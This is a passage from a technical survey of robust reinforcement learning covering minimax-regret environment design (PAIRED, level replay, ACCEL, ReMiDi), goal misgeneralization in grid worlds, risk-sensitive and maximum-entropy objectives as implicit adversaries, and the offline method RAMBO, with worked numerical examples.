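Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium in games with finitely many actions and steps, provided that each new policy is close to a best response. The proof relies on the number of deterministic policies being finite, but this offers little reassurance in practice because the number can be huge. Even a task with 48 states and 4 actions has about $8\times10^{28}$ deterministic policies.

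In one experiment, the adversary could alter both sensor readings and actions, but only gradually from one step to the next. The closest baseline used alternating training with the same kind of adversary. Against newly trained attackers of this kind, GRAD's returns were at least 10% higher than the baselines' on all five MuJoCo tasks and 30% higher on several. Longer training may explain part of the lead, since GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps depending on the task, compared with 2 or 10 million for the alternating baselines. On one V100 GPU, GRAD took about 20 hours for the smaller robots and 40 for Ant and Humanoid.

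### Rewarding diversity directly

Mehta and colleagues already used a repelling term to keep their simulator-proposing policies apart. Research from 2025 and 2026 that does the same for disturbance adversaries is hard to find, although related work exists. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) studies opposing populations of pursuers and evaders. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, train groups of policies to do a task well in different ways, by maximizing an objective based on

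$$\sum_i f_i-\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\;e^{-\|b_i-b_j\|^2/\ell^2}.$$

Here $f_i$ is a policy's quality, $b_i$ is a list of numbers describing its behavior, and $\ell$ sets how different two policies must be to avoid the penalty. Two identical policies of quality 1 score 1 together, the same as one alone, while two very different ones score almost 2. For disturbance adversaries, $f_i$ could measure the damage and $b_i$ the direction and timing of the pushes. A designer would have to choose the features in $b_i$ in advance, and adversaries that differed only in other ways would still count as copies.

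## Adversaries that maximize regret

A population can make the disturbances more varied, but each adversary still earns its reward by lowering the protagonist's return, and an environment in which every policy fails lowers it the most. Huang and colleagues avoided this in their Stackelberg game by rewarding the adversary for regret instead. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\xi$ is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return $\pi$ gets:

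$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\xi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi)-J(\pi,\xi).$$

The minimax regret objective, $\min_\pi\max_\xi\text{Regret}(\pi,\xi)$, selects the policy whose highest regret is lowest.

### Minimax regret and max-min compared

Suppose there are three environments, with best achievable returns of 10, 4 and 0.

| | First | Second | Third | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
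| **Best achievable** | 10 | 4 | 0 | | |
| **Capable policy** | 9 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Standing still** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Max-min selects standing still because of a 1-point difference in the third environment, where no policy can achieve anything. Minimax regret selects the capable policy, which scores within 1 point of the best policy in every environment.

In the example of the robot with two gaits, suppose the disturbance can have any strength up to a limit. Max-min training selects the slow gait once the limit reaches 1.6, and the robot stops walking once it reaches 12. With minimax regret, these thresholds rise to 3.2 and 32. Setting the limit too high therefore does less harm, but the worst-case return can be lower. At a limit of 3, minimax regret selects the fast gait, whose lowest return is 35 points below the slow gait's.

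Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) prove in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that minimax regret works well for tasks with a clear notion of success. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures, then every minimax regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible.

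Neither max-min nor domain randomization has this property. In one of their examples, a reliable policy scores 75 in each of five environments, which counts as success. Five other policies each score 100 in four environments and fail with 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Each of these five averages 80 under uniform sampling, so domain randomization ranks them above the reliable policy. Changing the sampling probabilities doesn't help, because at least one of the five always averages 80 or more. The reliable policy's highest regret is 25, compared with 100 for the others.

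### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues call their setting unsupervised environment design. An engineer supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and the training method sets their values to suit the current policy. A complete set of values is called a level.

Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks. The adversary builds levels, the protagonist learns the task, and a second policy called the antagonist plays the same levels to show what return is possible. Each round has four steps:

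1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

In an impossible maze, both policies score 0, so the adversary gets no reward. It gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails, because faster solutions score higher. With a limit of 250 steps, reaching the goal in 25 steps scores 0.91 and reaching it in 200 steps scores 0.28. Once the protagonist solves the short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones.

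At a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy, provided that the adversary and the antagonist are jointly a best response to it, meaning they couldn't raise the regret even by changing together. Without this condition, the theory guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. For example, suppose the adversary builds only empty rooms and neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can solve a maze. The adversary gains nothing by building a maze, since the antagonist would fail too, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve mazes it never sees. This is an equilibrium, yet the protagonist's true regret in mazes is high. The result also doesn't guarantee that training reaches any equilibrium.

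Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED in grid mazes where the agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. The adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks. They then ran the trained policies on mazes designed by people, without further training. In the Labyrinth maze, PAIRED policies reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for a max-min adversary and none for domain randomization. In a second hard maze, PAIRED succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two methods never did. These rates come from five training runs with ten trials each.

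The adversary was hard to train. In an alternative design, it chose what to put in each grid square, one at a time. The policies trained with it learned to solve paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main design. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an untrained adversary of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes. Both policies fail in such mazes, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary has nothing to learn from.

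### Replacing the learned adversary with search

Computing the exact regret for a level requires knowing the best possible return in that level, which usually means training a separate policy for each one. PAIRED uses its antagonist's return instead, which takes less compute but underestimates regret wherever the antagonist plays badly. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, also found that PAIRED often built simple car-racing tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

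They replaced the learned adversary with random search and a memory of high-scoring levels. Their method, robust prioritized level replay, randomly chooses between two kinds of step:

- Generate a random level, run the protagonist in it without updating the policy, estimate the regret, and store the level if the estimate is high enough.
- Pick a stored level, favoring high estimates and levels not used recently, then train the protagonist on it and update its estimate.

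The earlier version of level replay also trained on the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that leaving those updates out is better for robustness. If a share $1-p$ of training uses random levels and returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$, the worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the lowest possible by up to

$$2\,(B^+-B^-)(1-p).$$

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a tenth of training is on random levels, the excess can be up to 0.2. If half of training is on random levels, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Training only on stored levels reduces the excess to zero, assuming the regret scores are exact. In mazes and car racing, the new version transferred better than the earlier one to mazes and tracks designed by people, even though it learned from less data.

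The scores used in practice estimate regret without an antagonist. Positive value loss averages how much better the episode went than the critic predicted, counting only the time steps where it went better. MaxMC subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return the protagonist has ever had in that level. Neither estimate accounts for returns that the protagonist could achieve but never has. If a level's best possible return is 10 but the protagonist has always scored 0 and the critic predicts 0, both estimates are zero, the same as for an impossible level.

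Random search also rarely finds complex levels when there are many free parameters. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small random changes to stored levels after the protagonist trains on them. In a maze, a change might add or remove a few blocks or move the goal. ACCEL tests the altered level without training on it and stores it if its score is high. This works only if similar levels have similar regret.

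On mazes designed by people, ACCEL solved nearly all test levels and robust level replay solved less than 80%, as measured by the average of the middle half of the scores. Part of the gain may come from ACCEL's easier start, since it began with empty rooms while level replay drew mazes with up to 60 blocks from the outset.

### Regret that training can't reduce

Minimax regret limits only a policy's highest regret across environments, and sometimes no policy can lower that. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal hidden at one end of the crossbar. The policy scores 1 if it turns the right way and −1 otherwise. The best it can do is guess at random, which averages 0, so its regret is 1 whichever end holds the goal. In their ordinary mazes, regret is at most 0.9. A regret-maximizing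 adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, even after the protagonist has nothing more to learn from them, and a policy can satisfy the minimax regret objective while failing every ordinary maze.

The same can happen with physical disturbances. In the earlier example of bracing for an unseen push, a robot that braces left half the time has a regret of 3 against either push, and no policy can guarantee less. If all other disturbances cause a regret below 3, the adversary cannot increase regret by using them. A heavier torso causes less unavoidable regret when the policy has memory and can detect the extra mass.

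Beukman and colleagues propose solving a series of games. Their method, ReMiDi, first finds a minimax regret policy. It then fixes the policy's behavior in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary chose, and starts again on the remaining levels. The highest regret on the remaining levels can't increase from one game to the next, and the policy keeps its original minimax regret guarantee.

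The experiments used four simulated robots. In some levels, the adversary scaled each of the robot's motor commands by a fixed factor. In others, the policy had to guess an arbitrary hidden action and received a large reward or penalty depending on its guess. The table gives test returns for walking without a disturbance, averaged over ten training runs.

| Robot | Level replay with exact regret | Level replay with lowest return | ReMiDi |
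|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| HalfCheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Both baselines trained mostly on the guessing levels, so they hardly learned to walk. Beukman and colleagues built these tests to cause the problem, and they acknowledge that it hasn't been serious in many earlier benchmarks, partly because inaccurate regret estimates hide it. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels. They could compute this exactly for their tasks, but that may be impractical elsewhere.

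### What the regret estimates measure

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these regret estimates on a simulated wheeled robot that navigates by laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels on which a policy trained with level replay had success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC correlated slightly with the success rate and not at all with how much the policy could still learn from a level. Positive value loss did a little better, but it still gave high scores to many levels the policy had already mastered. They suspect that the critic predicts returns badly when the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

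They measured how much a policy can still learn from a level as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its success rate on that level. This learnability score is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero for levels the policy always or never solves. Their method regularly tests the policy on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest scores, and trains on a mix of these and random levels. It beat domain randomization, level replay and ACCEL in four navigation and grid-world settings. It also performed best when each policy was evaluated on its own worst levels among 10,000 random solvable ones.

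This objection applies to the regret estimates rather than to minimax regret itself, since training on exact regret worked well where Rutherford and colleagues could compute it. Learnability is easier to measure but lacks the minimax guarantee. A solvable level that the protagonist always fails has high regret but zero learnability, so the method excludes levels that a robot always fails until it succeeds on them at least occasionally.

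### Goal misgeneralization

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal competently. If the cheese in a maze is almost always in the top-left corner, a policy may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether regret-based training prevents it.

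Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training levels. Always going to the corner then lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average can end with this policy. But its regret in the rare levels can be close to 1, so a regret-maximizing adversary would choose those levels until the policy learned to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can tell which level it is in, and prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return for every mixture of levels.

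The researchers tested domain randomization, robust level replay and ACCEL in three grid worlds. In the first, the policy could learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese, and in the second, to a dish instead of the cheese. In the third, Keys and Chests, training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but most test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of training levels that revealed the true goal from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

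In the corner and key tasks, domain randomization learned the wrong goal until about 10% of levels revealed the right one. In the dish task, it needed about 1%. Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner task when 1% of levels revealed the right goal. ACCEL with exact regret, computed by solving each maze, was robust in all three tasks even when only 0.001% of levels did.

Other cases remained unsolved:

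- Level replay can repeat only levels it has already drawn, so it failed when the revealing levels were too rare. When there were none, ACCEL could succeed only if its changes were able to create them.
- In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Policies rarely got a high return by chance in the revealing levels, so the estimates there were too low and ACCEL chose other levels.

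The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels. If the simulator rewards the wrong behavior there, regret-based training reinforces it.

### Regret and physical disturbances

Most of this evidence comes from mazes and games, where the level stays fixed for an episode. Masses and friction coefficients can stay fixed too, but a push that reacts to the robot doesn't. For example, an adversary could topple every robot that starts with its left foot. Since a robot that starts with its right foot would walk freely, the failure counts as avoidable and the regret is high. Another adversary could topple every robot that starts with its right foot, and a protagonist that can't tell which adversary it faces can only guess. Training against regret therefore still needs realistic limits on what the adversary may do.

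When Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on Hopper, their adversary added a torque to each joint but observed only the time step, so it could plan a sequence of torques but not respond to the robot. Its maximum torque rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 iterations. From then on, a max-min adversary kept the return at zero, while PAIRED's adversary left the task solvable. The PAIRED policy also performed better when mass and friction were changed. These results show that maximizing regret protects against a torque limit that is set too high. The experiment didn't include a max-min adversary with a well-chosen limit, so it can't show that maximizing regret is better than tuning the limit carefully.

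*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) reports the broadest test on walking robots. It compares 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, with five training runs for each combination of method and robot. Eight parameters set the terrain's slopes, steps, gaps and bumps, and an episode succeeded if the robot covered a set distance without falling. The hand-designed curriculum in the table moves robots to harder ground when they succeed and to easier ground when they cover too little distance. Each cell gives the success rate on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, then on kinds of terrain not used in training.

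| Method | Go1 robot | Barkour robot |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization, full difficulty range | 35% / 30% | 21% / 22% |
| Domain randomization, easy terrain only | 62% / 39% | 60% / 28% |
| PAIRED | 29% / 37% | 23% / 27% |
| Robust level replay | 46% / 38% | 34% / 37% |
| ACCEL | 54% / 45% | 55% / 38% |
| Hand-designed curriculum | 62% / 46% | 60% / 43% |

Training on easy terrain was enough to raise domain randomization from well below ACCEL to above it on the random terrain, although the mild test conditions favor this kind of training. On the unfamiliar terrain, ACCEL was ahead by 6 to 10 points, so choosing levels adaptively helped there. But the hand-designed curriculum, which uses no regret estimate, did at least as well as ACCEL in every column.

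Of the 20 combinations of five robots and four sets of test terrain, the hand-designed curriculum was the best method or not significantly worse than the best in 13. ACCEL achieved this in 11, PAIRED in one, and robust level replay in none. PAIRED also took almost twice as long to train, because the antagonist needs its own simulated experience.

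## Robustness from entropy and risk-sensitive objectives

A learned adversary usually needs its own network. Some objectives make the protagonist robust without a second network, because maximizing them is mathematically equivalent to playing against a particular adversary. A formula gives that adversary's best strategy, so the adversary needs no training.

### The adversary in an exponential objective

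Let $R$ be the return of an episode and $P$ the probability distribution of outcomes when the policy runs in the training simulator. Ordinary training maximizes the mean, $\mathbb{E}_P[R]$. Risk-sensitive control can instead maximize

$$-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\beta R}\big],$$

where low returns count for more because $e^{-\beta R}$ is largest when $R$ is small. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this quantity as a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is worth as much as the gamble. The number $\beta>0$ sets the aversion to risk, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 the objective becomes the mean.

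The same quantity is also the outcome of a game against an adversary that changes the probabilities:

$$-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\frac1\beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

The adversary replaces $P$ with a distribution $Q$. The first term on the right is the mean return under $Q$, and the second is a penalty for the change, equal to $1/\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$. The divergence is zero when $Q=P$ and grows as the two distributions move apart. A larger $\beta$ reduces the penalty and so makes the adversary stronger. The adversary's best choice is a $Q(x)$ proportional to $P(x)\,e^{-\beta R(x)}$.

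Suppose a policy fails with probability 0.1, and its return is 0 when it fails and 10 otherwise. Its mean return is 9. With $\beta=0.5$, the average of $e^{-\beta R}$ is $0.1+0.9e^{-5}\approx0.106$, and the risk-sensitive value is $-2\ln 0.106\approx4.49$. The table compares some of the adversary's options.

| Probability of failure under $Q$ | Mean return | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no change) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
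| 0.5 | 5 | 1.02 | 6.02 |
| 0.94 | 0.57 | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The adversary's best option raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to about 0.94, and the resulting total is the risk-sensitive value. A policy that always returns 5 would rank higher, although its mean is 4 points lower. At $\beta=0.1$, the risky policy has a value of 8.41 and ranks first.

The identity also implies that if the real distribution of outcomes is $Q$, the mean return is at least the risk-sensitive value minus $\text{KL}(Q\|P)/\beta$. This guarantee can be quite loose. For instance, if the real robot fails with probability 0.3, the guaranteed mean is 4.18, while the actual mean is 7.

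Chow, Tamar and colleagues showed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that CVaR has a similar adversary, with a fixed budget for model errors instead of a penalty. Doubling every return doubles CVaR, but in this example it raises the exponential value only from 4.49 to 4.60. A designer who rescales the rewards therefore has to rescale $\beta$ too.

### From exponential costs to robust control

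The link to control theory is older than H-infinity control. *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) studies linear systems with random noise and a cost that is the exponential of a quadratic. It shows that the best controllers are the same as those for a cooperative and a noncooperative game. Unlike the best controller for an ordinary quadratic cost, they depend on the size of the noise.

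One step is enough to show why. Suppose the controller brings the state to $m$, Gaussian noise $w$ with variance $\sigma^2$ is added, and the cost is $(m+w)^2$. Then

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta(m+w)^2}\big]=\frac{m^2}{1-2\beta\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

Now replace the noise with an adversary that adds a push $d$ and pays $\eta^2d^2$ for it, the price that Morimoto and Doya used:

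$$\max_d\big[(m+d)^2-\eta^2d^2\big]=\frac{m^2}{1-1/\eta^2}.$$

The two expressions depend on $m$ in the same way if $\eta^2=1/(2\beta\sigma^2)$, so they lead to the same controller. For example, if $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=1/8$, then $\eta=2$. If $\beta$ rises to $1/2$, $\eta$ falls to 1. The exponential cost then becomes infinite, and the adversary in the game can raise its payoff without limit by applying larger disturbances.

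Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, extended the equivalence to decision processes in general. In terms of rewards, maximizing the exponential objective is the same as solving

$$\max_\pi\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_t r_t+\frac1\beta\sum_t\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\big\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_0$ is the nominal transition function and $p$ is the adversary's. (Osogami writes $\gamma$ for $\beta$ and prints the price as $\gamma$, but his own definition requires $1/\gamma$.) Dynamic programming can solve this problem about as easily as an ordinary one, while finding the best policy for an explicit uncertainty set can be intractable.

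The adversary can make a next state more or less likely, but it can't introduce one that has zero probability under the nominal model, because the divergence would be infinite. In the MuJoCo tasks, only the starting state is random. If the policy is also deterministic, the adversary can change only the distribution of starting states, so the exponential objective gives no protection against a push or a heavier torso.

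The designer therefore has to put some variation into the simulator. When the simulator draws random forces at every step, the adversary incurs a penalty for each step at which it changes their distribution, so it tends to make changes when the robot is vulnerable. A mass drawn once per episode adds only one penalty. For example, if one robot in 100 is heavy, making the heavy robot certain has a divergence of $\ln 100\approx4.6$, however long the episode lasts. Kim and Sreenath's weights for an ensemble of simulators have the same exponential form.

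Training is still difficult, even with only one player. In the example above, a batch of ten episodes contains no failure 35% of the time, and the estimated value is then 10 instead of 4.49. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) also notes that the exponential makes the critic's equation nonlinear, and adds mechanisms to stabilize the critic's training. Even basic algorithms are recent. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) claims the first algorithms for exponential utility with discounted rewards that are based on Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values.

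### Entropy as protection against changed rewards

SAC's entropy bonus implies another adversary. Written out, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\tau\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

QARL used the entropy bonus to stabilize a game between two learners, but here there is only one learner. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's worst-case return over a set of changed reward functions. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) corrected an odd consequence of their formula in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*.

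In a problem with one state, two actions that earn 2 and 1, and $\tau=1$, the policy that maximizes return plus entropy picks the first action 73% of the time and scores 2.31. This is more than either action earns because the implied adversary's supposed worst case raises both rewards to 2.31, and a guarantee for higher rewards isn't much use.

Brekelmans and colleagues replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$, again measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the reference picks both actions equally often, the change lowers every policy's value by $\ln 2\approx0.69$ and does not affect which policy is best. But the implied adversary now lowers the first reward from 2 to 1.62 and raises the second from 1 to 1.62.

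| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2 | 1 |
| Probability under the best policy | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Adversary's reward, entropy bonus | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Adversary's reward, divergence penalty | 1.62 | 1.62 |

If $\Delta r(s,a)$ is the amount the adversary subtracts from a reward, its limit in every state is

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\Delta r(s,a)/\tau}\le1.$$

The adversary can't lower the reward of every action in a state, because lowering one requires raising another. For a given policy $\pi$, the worst case is to subtract $\Delta r=\tau\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from the reward, so the actions that $\pi$ favors more than the reference policy $\pi_0$ does lose reward.

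Brekelmans and colleagues computed this adversary's choices in a grid world that gives 5 points for a pill and −1 for stepping into water. When the agent was next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving to the goal and raised the reward for moving toward the water. A larger $\tau$ made the policy more random and protected it against larger reward reductions. Eysenbach and Levine's formula left out the reference policy, and so had suggested the opposite, that more weight on entropy shrinks the set of rewards the policy is robust to.

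Changing the reward function changes the score a robot gets for the same motions, whereas changing the dynamics takes it to different states. Suppose a heavier torso makes a fall 1 percentage point more likely at some step, and a fall loses 900 points of later reward. The heavier torso then lowers the return by 9 points on average. At $\tau=0.2$, the implied adversary subtracts only $0.2\ln2\approx0.14$ from the reward for an action that the policy picks twice as often as the reference does. That amount depends on the action probabilities and not on how much the robot could lose in the next state. Brekelmans and colleagues point to a method by Esther Derman and colleagues that covers changed dynamics by regularizing the value estimates instead of the policy.

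### The theorem on changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem does concern dynamics, but it requires training on a different reward. For a positive reward $r$ and episodes of $T$ steps, the transformed reward is

$$\bar r(s_t,a_t)=\frac1T\log r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}\big[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

The logarithm penalizes very low rewards. Two steps that earn 5 each have the same total as two that earn 9.9 and 0.1, but ignoring the entropy terms, the theorem guarantees 10 for the first pair and only about 2 for the second. The last term rewards actions with uncertain outcomes, which are harder for an adversary to exploit. It is constant if the noise is the same everywhere, but otherwise computing it requires knowing the dynamics.

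Write $J_{\text{ent}}(\pi;p,r)$ for the return plus entropy bonus, with $\tau=1$, under dynamics $p$ and reward $r$. For every $\tilde p$ in a certain set,

$$J_{\text{ent}}(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;T\exp\big(J_{\text{ent}}(\pi;p,\bar r)\big).$$

Maximum-entropy training on $\bar r$ therefore raises a lower bound on performance under all those dynamics. The proof rewrites the return under $\tilde p$ as a weighted average over episodes from $p$. Taking logarithms turns the weights into terms added to the reward, so the change in dynamics can be treated as a change in reward, and the earlier result for rewards applies.

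The set contains every $\tilde p$ for which, on average over episodes,

$$\sum_t\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\le\varepsilon,$$

with integrals in place of the inner sum for continuous problems. The adversary can spend the budget $\varepsilon$ on large changes in a few states or small ones in many. Making a common outcome rare is expensive.

To show that the set isn't trivial, Eysenbach and Levine prove that $\varepsilon$ is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy. With four actions, the inner sum is at least 4 for any $\tilde p$, including the unchanged dynamics, so every step uses at least $\log4$ of the budget, while the policy's entropy is at most $\log4$. Unless the policy is completely random, this lower bound is therefore too small to guarantee that the set contains any dynamics. The exact formula for $\varepsilon$ has another term that may make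 the budget large enough, but its size depends on the problem.

### What "some" excludes

The title promises only "some" robust problems, and the exclusions matter for robots:

- **Shifts without extra noise.** In a one-dimensional example with Gaussian noise, the adversary may shift the next state if it also makes the motion noisier. By Eysenbach and Levine's calculation, the cost is infinite if the noise stays the same. A heavier torso changes how the robot moves without making it noisier.
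- **Deterministic simulators with continuous states.** The theorem requires the next state to have finite entropy, and in the standard MuJoCo tasks it doesn't.
- **Rewards that can be zero or negative.** The logarithm is then undefined, as when HalfCheetah runs backward.
- **Policies with the randomness switched off.** Engineers often run a trained SAC policy by always taking its average action, and the theorem doesn't cover that policy.

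Eysenbach and Levine say they don't know how their set relates to the sets used in H-infinity control or to those defined by a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to either kind of set.

### Tests against trained adversaries

Eysenbach and Levine used five training runs to compare SAC with both action-robust variants from Tessler and colleagues on MuJoCo robots with altered masses. SAC with a large entropy coefficient did at least as well as the variants. They don't report using the transformed reward, so the experiment tests ordinary SAC more than the theorem.

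The variants build on DDPG, which is older than SAC, so the base algorithm could explain the result. To check this, the researchers gave the variants larger networks, a second critic or more exploration noise. These changes helped little, except that larger networks made the probabilistic variant the best method on Hopper for large masses. The second critic generally made performance worse, perhaps because it weakened the adversary. Still, some methods are harder to beat than these variants, as Nie and colleagues' comparison with TD3 showed.

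Other experiments show more clearly what entropy does. In a simulated pushing task, a policy trained without an entropy bonus always moved the puck along the same route, so an obstacle placed there at test time blocked the puck. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes, some of which avoided the obstacle. When a disturbance moved the puck mid-episode, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger displacements.

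In a peg-insertion task, the researchers searched for the hole position that most hurt each trained policy's performance. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond 2 cm neither did. This is good evidence of robustness to an adversarially chosen disturbance, though only for the position of one object.

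Adding the same noise everywhere doesn't have this effect. In a navigation task, a standard policy with added noise could get round a new obstacle only by straying into areas with a large penalty. The maximum-entropy policy kept its actions precise near those areas and became more random later.

The test of changed rewards is much weaker evidence. On four MuJoCo-style tasks, only SAC did well under the worst-case reward, $r-\log\pi$. But the average of $r-\log\pi$ is the return plus entropy, which SAC is trained to maximize and the other methods are not.

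### Choosing the disturbances

An entropy bonus is easier to use than a learned adversary. It needs no second network, alternating updates or force limit, and training can't cycle between two players' strategies because there is only one player. The engineer sets a single coefficient, which controls how much protection the policy gets. The formulas determine what it is protected against, so an engineer who knows that the payload varies by 2 kg, or that motor commands arrive late, can't tailor the entropy bonus to that knowledge.

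In principle, choosing a suitable training reward could avoid this problem when the reward changes. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any set of reward functions, maximum-entropy training on some reward gives a policy with the best worst-case return. However, the proof uses the logarithm of the robust policy as that reward, so the designer would already have to know the policy. Eysenbach and Levine tried an approximation on ten small problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. It reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for random choice. These problems have no dynamics, so the result doesn't extend to a changed robot.

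Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found that the entropy bonus can make training fail on control tasks that need precise actions, including tasks that algorithms without the bonus can learn. A coefficient large enough to give useful robustness may therefore be too large for the agent to learn the task.

The exponential objective gives the engineer more control. Its adversary reweights whatever the simulator produces, so an engineer who randomizes payloads and delays gets protection against bad payloads and delays. The engineer must still specify the same parameters and ranges as in domain randomization, and the adversary can't go beyond those ranges.

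## Adversarial learned models of the environment

The exponential objective reweights outcomes from a simulator, but some machines have no simulator, only a record of past operation. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such a record, a fixed dataset of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, without new interaction. It suits systems on which trial and error would be costly or dangerous. One approach is to fit a neural network to the data and use the network as the simulator. The learned model can also serve as the adversary.

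### Why a policy exploits a learned model

A dynamics model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Standard training maximizes the probability the model assigns to recorded transitions, so it does not correct predictions for actions missing from the data. The model will be too optimistic about some of these actions, and policy optimization will favor them.

Suppose 100 untried actions are each worth 50, and the model's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate is then about 75 on average. If the best action in the data is worth 60, the policy chooses an untried action worth 50 instead.

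Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, show this in a one-dimensional problem. Actions range from −1 to 1, but the data contain only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. The fitted model was accurate within that range but overestimated the results of actions near 1. SAC trained in this model chose an action near 1.

Earlier methods subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the model was uncertain. This requires a reliable measure of uncertainty, which neural networks often don't provide.

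### How RAMBO trains the model

RAMBO uses a max-min objective instead. Let $D$ be the dataset and $\hat P_{\text{fit}}$ the model that fits it best. The policy solves

$$\max_\pi\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal U_D}J(\pi,\hat P),\qquad \mathcal U_D=\Big\{\hat P:\ \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat P_{\text{fit}},\hat P)^2\big]\le\kappa\Big\}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. The average covers only states and actions in the dataset, so the adversary can change the dynamics everywhere else. In the one-dimensional problem, it can make an action of 1 lead to a terrible state without contradicting any recorded transition. After training with RAMBO, the policy chose an action of about 0.3, the best one in the data.

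If the true dynamics belong to $\mathcal U_D$, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the true return. Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun had earlier proved that, with enough data, the policy that maximizes this worst-case return does nearly as well as any policy whose states and actions the data cover.

The algorithm approximates this game as follows:

1. Fit seven networks to the data and keep the five that best predict 1,000 held-out transitions.
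2. Start from states in the dataset and run the current policy in the learned model for two or five steps.
3. Update the policy with SAC on equal shares of real and generated transitions.
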